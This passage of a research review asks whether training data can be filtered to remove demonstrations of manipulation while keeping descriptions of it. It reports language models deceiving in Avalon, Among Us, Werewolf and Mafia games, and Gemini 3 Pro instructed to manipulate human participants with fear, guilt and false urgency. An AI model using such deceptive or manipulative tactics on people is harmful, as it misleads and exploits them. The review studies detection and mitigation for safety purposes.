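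Deception games also have a right answer. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version of Avalon in which two of five players are secretly Evil and try to sabotage the group's missions. One of the three Good players, the Investigator, has to identify them from the mission results and what players say. Language models generated all the dialogue for 250 games, following a list of 37 tactics that includes cherry-picking, reverse accusation and evidence sharing.

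They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reproduce the Investigator's reasoning. For each player, that reasoning gives the case for and against them, a level of suspicion, and what they believe and want others to believe. A second version also learned to name each speaker's tactic. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each detector named exactly the two Evil players in 25 new games. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

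| Detector | Both Evil players identified |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, asked for reasoning | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, asked for reasoning and tactics | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on reasoning | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on reasoning and tactics | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% |

The four large models, all current in 2026, had no training on the game but did far better than chance, and one matched the best trained detector. Tactic labels may have helped the trained model, but the difference is only two games out of 25, and the result with labels comes from a single training run, while the result without them is an average of three.

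Feedback on the right answer mattered more. Imitating the Investigator's reasoning got the model to 39%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 64% when the rewards depended on suspecting the right players. The model ended at 33% with an earlier set of rewards, some of which it could earn in full without identifying anyone. This small model therefore needed cases on which to test its judgement as well as good explanations.

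When tested on 20 games between people, training helped the model identify Evil players over the course of a game, but did not reliably help by the end. The version trained on reasoning got the final answer right 40% of the time, the same as before training. Training on machine-written lies may only partly help a model detect human ones, which is a concern for developers who hope to replace real scam messages with synthetic ones.

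AVCORP's design resembles the *loss masking* that Rathi and Radford tried, since the model was shown the deceivers' lines but trained to produce only the analysis. Saad and colleagues argue that the reasoning doesn't teach deception, because it is always on the Investigator's side, but they acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate the labelled lines. A developer who had filtered demonstrations out of pretraining could use the same design later to restore the model's ability to recognise manipulation, at some risk of also restoring its ability to manipulate.

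### How many examples a description can replace

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) uses numerical tasks to express the value of a description in a prompt as a number of demonstrations. In the paper's main model, a task consists of *d* unknown numbers, and each demonstration gives some noisy information about them. A description gives an estimate of each number with precision *c*, so a higher *c* means a more specific description.

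If little else is known, the average squared error of the best prediction from the description alone is *d/c*. After *t* demonstrations and no description, it is *d/(t − d − 1)*. The two are equal when

t = c + d + 1.

With *d* = 5 and *c* = 100, one description is worth about 106 demonstrations. This supports the idea that a good description can replace many demonstrations, but only if it is certain to apply. If there is a 10% chance that it concerns some other task, it is worth only 4.7 demonstrations, and making it more specific hardly helps. After the reader has seen 100 demonstrations, the same uncertain description is worth another 83.5, because the reader can use the demonstrations to judge whether it applies.

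By analogy, a model trained only on warnings may be unable to identify which are outdated, exaggerated or about a different kind of message. Adding a few real scam messages to its training data could make all the warnings more useful. The mathematics doesn't apply directly, because recognising a scam is not the same as estimating five numbers, and Nguyen and colleagues studied prompts rather than training data.

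Their tests of language models suggest that reasoning also matters. Six models had to combine a stated description with a few observations. None of the five tested without reasoning got even a third of the value out of a highly specific description. With reasoning, four of the six predicted almost as well as the theoretical optimum. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models compared stored facts far better after writing them out.

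### Why the model studies cannot settle the question

Every language model in these experiments was pretrained on text that almost certainly included scams, manipulative film dialogue and coercive messages. When GPT-4 Turbo applied a definition of feigned innocence, it could draw on examples of lying in its training data. Its success therefore doesn't show that a definition is enough without examples. The model may already have learned the concept and used the definition only to identify which concept the researchers meant.

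The poor results are equally ambiguous. GPT-5 Chat had presumably read far more demonstrations than any person, yet it flagged most of the harmless ReaMent dialogues as manipulative. Evidently, a model can see many unlabelled demonstrations in pretraining and still be poor at telling manipulation from harmless dialogue. A modest number of labelled demonstrations with explanations did help. Filtering might therefore do little harm if a developer supplies labelled examples afterwards, but these studies can't measure the loss because they didn't vary the pretraining data. Longpre and colleagues did vary it, and their filtered models became somewhat worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

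### Training people to detect lies

Research on people has the same limit, because everyone has been lied to, but it includes decades of controlled comparisons of different kinds of training.

*Effectiveness of Deception Detection Training* (Driskell, 2012) combined 16 studies and found that training improved people's accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average. The benefit depended on the type and content of the training. Training can give people information about the signs of lying, let them practise on recorded statements, tell them whether their judgements were right, or combine these. Information is the closest equivalent to description, whereas practice and feedback require examples.

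Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, analysed 30 studies and found a smaller average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation. Training worked best when it taught people about what liars and truth-tellers say, such as the kinds of detail a truthful account tends to include. Feedback had only a small effect, as did training on body language and tone of voice. This is encouraging for the recognition claim, since an accurate description of the right cues helped more than being told the answers. The AVCORP result was different, perhaps because a person in a short experiment gets feedback on a handful of statements, while a model gets it on thousands of attempts.

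They also analysed lies and truths separately. Training improved people's accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by only 0.06. People probably learned to discriminate somewhat better, because their accuracy on truths should have fallen if they had merely become more suspicious. When training gave people cues to truthfulness instead, only their accuracy on truths improved. People seem to get better at spotting whatever the training describes. A corpus with many fraud warnings but few descriptions of honest persuasion might therefore leave a model better at recognising fraud than honest persuasion.

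### Explaining tactics or practising them

*Inoculation* trains people to resist manipulation by exposing them to a weakened form of it in advance, as a vaccine does with a disease. Some versions explain the tactics and others have people use them, which makes this research unusually relevant to the proposal.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about tactics such as scapegoating, false dichotomies and emotionally manipulative language (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched a video were better at recognising the tactic and telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. In a further trial on YouTube with about 22,600 people, viewers' recognition of the tactics improved by about 5% on average.

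The videos mostly describe manipulation tactics, but they also demonstrate them with harmless examples, including scenes from well-known films and cartoons. The closest equivalent in a training corpus is a document that mixes description with a mild or invented example, which a strict filter would remove. The results suggest that brief explanations work when they come with a few such examples, but don't show what would happen without any.

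In the browser game *Bad News*, players act as a fake-news publisher and win followers by using manipulative tactics. If recognising manipulation depended on practice at producing it, games like this should work especially well. Early studies reported that players rated misinformation as less reliable afterwards. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data on *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, and found that players had also become more sceptical of true news, with no clear gain in their ability to tell true news from fake.

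This criticism doesn't apply to all inoculation research. Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments, also separating discrimination from response bias, and found that inoculation improved discrimination on average without making people more suspicious in general. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that adding exercises with feedback to inoculation games improved players' discernment. Playing the manipulator may be a poor way to learn about honest messages because the game contains so few of them. The equivalent mistake for a language model would be to train it to detect scams without including enough genuine bills.

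Overall, this research gives no sign that people need to produce manipulation to recognise it. The case for seeing examples is stronger, particularly when they include both manipulative and non-manipulative ones, correctly labelled.

### Phishing training at work

Laboratory gains can shrink when people have other things to do. In a randomised trial reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Employees who fell for a message immediately saw training material, unless they were in the control group. Some of the material gave general advice, and some explained the warning signs in the message they had just fallen for.

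Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than the control group's. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to fall for later messages, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. Most people spent a minute or less on the material.

The trial counted how often employees fell for phishing messages but not how often they wrongly suspected genuine ones, so even a large improvement could have come from employees becoming more suspicious of all messages. It is also weak evidence on whether explanations are enough to teach recognition, because so many employees barely read them, whereas a language model processes every token of the fraud warnings in its training data.

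## Recognition and performance measured side by side

Filtering by text type can work only if recognition and performance can change separately. If they can, some existing models should be better at one than the other. A few recent studies measure how well models deceive and how well they detect deception, mostly through party games in which some players have to lie.

### Ratings for deceiving and detecting

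In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game of that name, set on a spaceship. Five of the seven players are crewmates, who have tasks to finish. The other two are impostors, who pretend to do tasks while killing crewmates. When someone reports a body or presses an emergency button, the players discuss what happened and vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors. Impostors win by outnumbering the crewmates or lasting until time runs out.

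The models received the rules and no examples of deceptive play, but they still came up with deceptions. After killing a player, one impostor called an emergency meeting to turn attention to the others.

The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models and rated each model with the Elo system from chess. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400)),

where R is the impostor's rating and C is the average rating of the crewmates it faces. A win raises its deception rating by 32 × (1 − E), and a loss lowers it by 32 × E. For example, an impostor rated 1600 has a 64% chance against crewmates who average 1500, so it gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. Each model's games as a crewmate give it a detection rating in a similar way.

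Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek R1, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were no better than those of older and smaller models. Deception ratings also rose with release date between early 2024 and spring 2025, while detection ratings did not. In 400 separate games between Llama 3.3 70B and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4, Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

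The game's rules may explain part of this difference. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and a crewmate who identifies an impostor still needs the others' votes. The detection rating therefore measures recognition only loosely. The deception rating also reflects more than lying, because an impostor has to plan when and where to kill. Reinforcement learning could improve that planning without making the lies more convincing.

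Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked inside Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical features. They tested how well individual features separated impostors' output from crewmates'. A score of 0.5 means a feature doesn't separate them, and a score below 0.5 means it is more active for crewmates.

| Label of the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.85 |
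| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deceptive behaviour | 0.68 |
| Descriptions of deceptive claims in harmful content | 0.64 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.18 |

The researchers suggest that the last feature may respond to analysing deception rather than carrying it out. This is plausible, because crewmates spend their meetings on such analysis. It would mean that the model represents talking about deception and deceiving as partly separate things, which would support the hypothesis. But the two other features whose labels mention discussion or description were more active for impostors, and all the labels were written by software.

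### Judging one statement at a time

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, had language models play 100 games of Werewolf and tried to measure which statements were lies and who believed them, since the result of a game doesn't show either. Two of the eight players were Werewolves, who chose a victim each night and posed as ordinary villagers by day. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was.

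The Werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, with no winner in the rest. The listeners' judgements were right only 52% of the time. When they called a statement deceptive, the speaker agreed in 72% of cases, but random accusations would have done almost as well because speakers labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive. According to the published counts, listeners flagged 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of the others, a d′ of about 0.3. Their suspicions did become more accurate as the games went on. Average suspicion of Werewolves rose from 52% to 62%, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%.

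The study is weak evidence about the size of any gap. Only the speakers themselves labelled which statements were deceptive. Villagers, who had no role to hide, labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, compared with 76% for Werewolves. Villagers may have counted keeping a suspicion private as deception by omission. The paper's figures also conflict. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of Werewolves' turns, but its breakdown by role covers 324 statements and implies the 76% rate for Werewolves.

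Scores are also hard to interpret when a model plays against copies of itself. If the liars win, the model may be good at lying or bad at detecting lies. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, reduced this problem by having the same detector judge games from different players. They ran 35 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, among copies of GPT-4o, and took 28 human games from an existing dataset. GPT-4 Turbo then read each transcript up to a certain day and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one suspect was in the mafia.

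| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| Average | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The detector named both members of the mafia in 8% of GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of human ones. The sample is too small to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people in this game. The difference in the averages is less than its standard error, which is about seven points even if every transcript is treated as independent evidence. The transcripts aren't all independent, because the same game appears up to four times. The pattern also reverses on day 4, though only 17 games lasted that long.

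The two sets of transcripts also differ in message length, about 110 words for GPT-4o and six for the people. A liar who writes exactly like every other player may be hard to pick out for that reason alone. The judge was a language model, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o's lies would have fooled a person.

### Producing what a model cannot judge

Researchers noticed a more general version of this gap before they studied deception games. *The Generative AI Paradox* hypothesized that if a model and a person are equally good at producing something, the person will be better at judging it. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on 13 language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue. In one version of each task they had to write an answer, and in the other they had to choose one from a list. On ten of the tasks, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing,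 and on seven of those, both models did.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on how hard the wrong options were to rule out. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a document when the alternatives were off topic, but it did so only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways, while people remained accurate. A good scam differs only subtly from an honest message, so this weakness could matter for recognising manipulation.

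The researchers suggest that training is partly responsible, because it rewards a model for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where understanding helps with that. Their hypothesis compares models with people, so it doesn't imply that models are better at producing than at judging in absolute terms. The image models in the same study were more accurate at choosing pictures than at generating them.

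Newer models still show gaps between recognition and performance, but in both directions. *GuessBench* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on structures from the building game Minecraft. The model generated an acceptable picture in 80% of 100 cases but identified structures correctly only 40% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats the opposite gap as the usual one, with models checking answers better than they produce them. It argues that the 2023 paper examined a different class of task from factual questions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) concerns models that omit valid answers when listing acceptable ones, so their weakness seems to be in producing answers. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus narrowed the gap on some simple tasks, but it remained large for both on code.

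None of these papers tests manipulation. The deception games above roughly do, but the models they used, where identified, date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than chance at finding the Evil players in Saad and colleagues' Avalon games. The weak detection in older studies may therefore be a poor guide to how well current models detect deception.

### Manipulative cues and their effect on people

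Performance at fraud has to be measured on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro this way in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments this was their view of a policy, in finance it was how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health it was which of two supplements they preferred. They then learned more about the subject in one of three ways:

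- **Told to manipulate:** participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Given only the goal:** participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them or invent facts.
- **Cards:** participants read a set of cards that favoured one side.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their position again and had two chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers explained this at the end.

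Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only the goal. Yet their effects on people's beliefs and actions about policy did not differ significantly. Both did better than the cards on three of the four measures.

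In finance, the instruction to manipulate made the model better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but not at reversing them or at getting people to invest their bonus. In health, it made the model better at reversing beliefs. The researchers didn't count cues in these two domains because they had checked their cue detector only on policy conversations.

The association with success also differed between cues. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. A model may resort to fear when somebody is already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear backfires.

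These results show why a test of the proposal can't rely on counting tactics in a model's output. Suppose a developer removed demonstrations from the training data and manipulative cues fell from 30% of responses to 9%. The model might influence people as much as before, even though the filter would seem to have removed most of the manipulation. A count could also make the filter look less effective than it was. A filtered model could still write messages full of false urgency and guilt, having learned from warnings that manipulators use them, but persuade nobody.

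Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of the effect on people count every change of belief or behaviour, including changes due to good arguments. The model given only the goal may have succeeded mostly through honest persuasion. A fair test would measure how both the filtered and the unfiltered model affect people when told to manipulate them and when told to persuade them honestly. If the filter lowered only the effect of manipulation, it would have removed the intended skill, but if it lowered both effects, it would have made the model less persuasive in general. Phishing is easier to test because nobody has an honest reason to click a fake link, so the 2024 phishing trial could just count clicks.

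A single group of participants may not be enough either. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. The study also covered only models that manipulate people in conversation, not messages that a fraudster generates and sends.

### Whether good liars are good lie detectors

Studies of people give some reason to think the two abilities share a source. Wright, Berry and Bird review their 2012 experiment in *Deceptively simple* (2013). The 51 participants sat in small groups and took turns speaking for about 20 seconds on a topic such as banning smoking in public places. Speakers gave either their true opinion or a false one, according to a card, and the others judged which it was. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

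The participants whose lies were hardest to tell from their truths were also the best judges of other people. Neither intelligence nor emotional intelligence seemed to explain this, though only 31 participants took the IQ test.

*Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment with 75 people and again found a positive correlation (0.47) between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies. Differences in one skill accounted for about 22% of the variation in the other (0.47² ≈ 0.22). The average participant judged 51.5% of statements correctly, no better than chance, so the correlation mostly concerns small differences between people who were all bad at detecting lies. Both experiments come from the same laboratory, and two older studies without face-to-face interaction found no relationship.

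In the 2015 data, participants who considered lying more acceptable were also better liars but no better at detecting lies, which hints that the two skills can diverge. Wright and colleagues suggest that such people may lie more often and get more practice. If so, practice improved their lying without improving their ability to detect lies.

Experience of lying may even interfere with detecting lies. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, a 2024 experiment, people who lied more were more suspicious of others. A statistical model that ignored participants' own lying had an average d′ of 1.44, detecting lies much better than the participants did. The researchers conclude that people detect lies poorly partly because they judge others by their own behaviour.

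If one underlying ability supports both lying and detecting lies, a filter that weakens performance will probably weaken recognition too. But everyone has heard and told lies, so the correlation between the two skills in people can't show what a person would learn from descriptions alone. It may also overstate the link in models, since *The Generative AI Paradox* found that skill at producing and skill at judging went together more closely in people than in GPT-4.

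### A gap in the wrong direction

The proposal requires a model that recognises manipulation well but performs it badly. Most of the model studies instead suggest that models deceive better than they detect deception. This shows at most that performance doesn't guarantee recognition, and leaves open whether recognition can survive without performance. Recognising manipulation may require every skill that performing it does, plus others, in which case a filter could never remove the ability to perform it without damaging recognition.

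RoBERTa shows that a machine can recognise manipulation without being able to perform it. It matched GPT-4 Turbo at identifying vulnerabilities in Wang and colleagues' film dialogues, but it can't hold a conversation. RoBERTa learned to identify them from labelled demonstrations, though, which the filter would remove. It is also harmless because it can't write fluently, whereas the proposal is meant for models that can.

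Among fluent models, Phi-4 comes closest to the desired combination of strong recognition and weak performance, with its stronger record as a crewmate. The evidence is weak, because Phi-4 was better at catching impostors only in comparison with Llama and only in one set of games, which crewmates could also win by finishing tasks.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two abilities have no common scale. A model with a deception rating of 1600 and a detection rating of 1500 isn't necessarily a better liar than detector, since each rating depends on the opponents the model faced. The gap matters less for the proposal than how many people fall for the model's scams and whether the model detects enough scams to be useful without flagging too many honest messages.

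### What comparing models says about training data

Even a reliable pattern across many models would reveal little about the effect of their training text. In an invented example, suppose that the hypothesis is exactly right and that each model's two abilities are

performance = G + D

recognition = G + E,

where G is general ability, D is what the model learned from demonstrations, and E is what it learned from descriptions. Suppose also that the three vary independently across models, and that G varies the most, with a variance of 9 compared with 1 for each of the others. The correlation between performance and recognition is then

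9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9.

The abilities to recognize and perform manipulation would look almost inseparable across models that differ greatly in size and general skill, even though removing demonstrations would lower only performance. Those large differences can hide the effect of a particular kind of text.

A weak correlation would be just as inconclusive, because post-training can improve one ability without changing the other. The *Among Us* result may be an example. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the models' deception, but the proposal would filter data from a different stage of training. Models trained with reinforcement learning also tend to be newer, and may differ in size and training text.

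Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears twice among the 18 models, once with extended reasoning and once without. Both versions were pretrained on the same text, so any difference in their ratings must have another cause. Most leading developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check how much manipulation was in the corpus for most of the other models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think the models were probably trained on text about *Among Us*, but for the same reason they can't tell how much this helped.

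A useful comparison would use models of the same size and with the same post-training, change only the training text, and measure how well each model manipulates people and how well it spots manipulation in a mixed set of messages. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity experiments are the nearest equivalent so far. Filtering reduced toxic generation much more than it reduced recognition of toxicity, which is the direction the proposal needs. But the experiments measured something closer to how readily a model produces toxic text than to how well it can.

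## Whether descriptions and demonstrations can be separated in a corpus

To change only one kind of text, a developer needs a filter that can tell descriptions of manipulation from demonstrations across billions of documents. The FTC's advice page and the toll message are easy to sort. Other documents are harder to sort, either because they contain both kinds of text or because nobody can tell from the page whether the writer is manipulating anyone.

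### Documents that are hard to sort

The FBI's fraud warning quotes the toll message and explains its fake link, so a developer who deletes the whole warning to remove the message also loses the explanation. Court records pose the same problem on a larger scale, because they contain some of the longest and most realistic demonstrations and some of the most reliable explanations of them. In a romance fraud case, prosecutors may submit months of messages as evidence, and the judgment may quote the worst of them alongside the court's finding of what was false.

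A victim's account usually contains little of the manipulator's wording. A victim might write, "He said his daughter needed an operation, and a week later he asked for more." The filter should keep this as a description because it reports the manipulation in the victim's words. But it preserves the order of the fraudster's steps, and choosing that order is much of the skill in a long fraud.

Manipulation in a novel or play counts as a demonstration under the definition used here. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago drops hints that lead Othello to believe his wife is unfaithful, and between these scenes he tells the audience what he is planning. Cutting only his lines to Othello would follow the rule but make the play incoherent. Applying the rule to all fiction would remove a lot of text that teaches a model how lies affect the people who believe them. A developer could exempt fiction, but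 the corpus would then keep the dialogue of many skilled manipulators.

A negotiation manual that recommends tricks is still a description of manipulation, because the author is instructing readers, not manipulating them. Its sample lines are harder to classify, because the same line can be honest or manipulative depending on who uses it. For example, "My manager will only approve this price today" demonstrates manipulation unless the reader's manager has actually said so.

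Sales pages raise the same difficulty far more often. "Only two left at this price" is manipulative if the warehouse is full but useful if it's true, so a classifier that reads only the page can't label both cases correctly.

### What developers say they remove

Published accounts give no sign that developers separate descriptions of manipulation from demonstrations of it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. Some developers take text only from trusted sources, or follow links that Reddit users have upvoted. Others drop pages that look too unlike a reference collection such as Wikipedia, block certain websites, delete text containing listed words, or run a toxicity classifier. A few use human reviewers, and some only refer to their own safety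 policy.

None of these approaches distinguishes discussing a behaviour from engaging in it. A word list flags a slur in a history book as readily as one in an insult, and it would miss the toll message, which contains no word such a list would include.

Many model reports say little or nothing about filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models whose reports don't mention it, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The report on Google's Gemma says only that heuristics and classifiers remove "harmful or low-quality content". Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey mostly covers models from 2024 and earlier. They looked for filters meant to protect groups vulnerable to discrimination, so they could have missed a filter aimed at fraud.

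Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most pretraining corpora. One of the filters, a word list, removed 4.2% of the text that named Western women and 2.3% of the text that named Western men. A filter for manipulation could also remove more text about some groups than others, such as the groups that fraudsters target most.

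### Telling use from mention

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. A scammer uses the sentence "Pay by March 31", while a news report that quotes it only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could make this distinction. It drew on pairs of posts in which one person writes something hateful or false and another rebuts it, often repeating some of the wording.

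GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite error only about 4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, misclassified mention as use much less often, but it classified half of the actual misinformation as mention. A filter built on GPT-4 would therefore have deleted many descriptions, and one built on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have kept many demonstrations.

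GPT-4 was wrong more often about replies with quotation marks, even though the marks ought to help. When Gligorić and colleagues asked it whether replies were themselves misinformation, it wrongly said yes to 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. Judging by the percentages, only about 20 replies contained quotation marks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers had expected more errors on these replies because people tend to quote the most offensive wording directly.

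GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when the researchers gave it a definition of the distinction and some examples, and told it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly called hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.5%, and the share it wrongly called misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. But it also caught slightly less hate speech (78%, down from 80%) and misinformation (90%, down from 92%). GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do considerably better.

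But even a classifier that perfectly distinguished use from mention would not be enough to separate descriptions from demonstrations. A moderator could use it to leave the FBI's warning online, because the FBI quotes the toll message without trying to cheat anyone. In pretraining, however, the model is trained to predict the quoted message regardless of who quotes it or why. The developer therefore needs to know whether a document contains the manipulator's words, as well as whether its author is using them to manipulate.

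### Sorting web pages by intent

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the closest published attempt to separate descriptions from demonstrations. It sorts web pages into "topical" pages, which discuss a harm, and "toxic" pages, which promote or commit it, across five kinds of harm, including illegal activities. For example, it classes cybersecurity advice as topical and a detailed guide to financial fraud as toxic.

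This division resembles the one between descriptions and demonstrations, but it depends on the author's intent. A fraud guide is toxic in this scheme, although it is a description as defined here. A news report that quotes a fraudster at length is topical, although it contains a demonstration. The guide is arguably more dangerous than the news report, so a developer might want to remove some descriptions as well.

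Mendu and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed guidelines and examples, then compared its labels for 491 pages with those of two experts. In the table, precision is the share of pages labelled toxic that really were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages found.

| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 |
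| Misinformation and other ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Any toxic content | 0.87 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o did best on sexual content, which is often recognisable from its vocabulary, and worse on categories where the same words can appear in a description or a demonstration, as they can with manipulation. The result for illegal activities is based on only 21 toxic pages, and few of these are likely to have been scams. Perspective, the tool used for Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters, found only 51% of the toxic pages.

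GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so Mendu and colleagues used it to label 253,000 training pages for a much smaller classifier called HarmFormer. On new pages, HarmFormer reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people, so they don't count the mistakes HarmFormer learned from GPT-4o. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported an incident. A filter for manipulation that made the same mistake would delete case reports and news stories about fraud, which the proposal is supposed to keep.

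The researchers also estimated that 0.6% of pages in Common Crawl discussed illegal activities and 0.8% promoted them. In FineWeb, a cleaned corpus, the figures were 2.4% and 0.9%. Ordinary cleaning had greatly increased the share of pages discussing illegal activities, mainly because FineWeb has more news, health and legal pages and fewer shopping sites. Mendu and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the text that remains after their filter.

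### Sorting web pages by format

A simpler approach is to label each page by document type. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial, product page or creative writing.

Topic labels can't separate descriptions from demonstrations. WebOrganizer's guidelines put financial crime under "Finance & Business", so a fraud warning, a fake bank message and a genuine bank letter could all get the same label. Using an algorithm to group similar pages doesn't solve this. When Wettig and colleagues tried it, the groups matched topics much more closely than formats (0.46 versus 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). A developer therefore has to look for format deliberately.

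Once Wettig and colleagues had defined the formats, a small classifier could identify them with 91.8% accuracy overall and 80.5% on the hardest format. However, they measured accuracy only on pages where the large model that supplied the labels was at least 75% confident, which excluded 21% of pages. Hard cases such as court records and victims' accounts may well be more common among the excluded pages.

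Formats also correspond only roughly to the distinction between description and demonstration. "Audio Transcript" covers court hearings, podcasts and film scripts, and "Personal Blog" could contain a victim's story or a dishonest sales pitch. Each page gets a single label for its most prominent format, so the FBI's warning would count as an organisation's announcement, and its label would not show that it quotes a scam. Format labels would work best as a quick first pass. A developer could keep most encyclopedia-style articles about fraud and put more effort into checking comment sections, transcripts and spam.

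### How the errors add up

Suppose a corpus contains a million documents related to manipulation, of which 600,000 are descriptions, 250,000 are demonstrations and 150,000 are mixed. All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier catches 95% of the demonstrations and wrongly removes 5% of the descriptions. It leaves 12,500 demonstrations in the corpus and loses 30,000 descriptions.

Those losses look tolerable, but they don't include the mixed documents. The table shows the results of three ways of treating these, assuming that the developer can identify them all and that cutting out quotations completely cleans 90% of them.

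| Treatment of mixed documents | Documents that still contain a demonstration | Documents lost that contained a description |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them whole | 162,500 | 30,000 |
| Delete them | 12,500 | 180,000 |
| Cut out the quotations | 27,500 | 30,000 |

If the developer keeps the mixed documents, they make up 92% of the documents that still demonstrate manipulation. Deleting them makes the loss of descriptions six times as large, and the lost descriptions include those that set an explanation beside an example. Cutting out quotations is clearly the best of the three options by these counts, provided that someone can find where each quotation begins and ends.

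Counting documents somewhat overstates the problem, because a quoted toll message makes up only a small part of a fraud warning. But models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short passages in English documents. And one court record may quote more manipulation than dozens of scam messages contain.

The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. If the classifier had the overall recall of Mendu and colleagues' GPT-4o labels, 0.79, it would leave 52,500 demonstrations in the corpus instead of 12,500. If it mistook descriptions for demonstrations as often as GPT-4 mistook mention for use in replies to hate speech, it would remove 120,000 descriptions. The second figure is probably too high, because every reply in that test repeated or discussed harmful claims, while many descriptions of manipulation quote nothing.

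Errors on unrelated text could outnumber all of these. If the corpus had a billion documents and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of those unrelated to manipulation, it would delete about 999,000 of them, four times the number of demonstrations it correctly removed. These would probably be genuine bills, charity appeals and sales pages, which a model needs to learn what honest requests for money look like. Losing them would therefore probably do more harm than losing a random 0.1% of the corpus, which would hardly affect the model.

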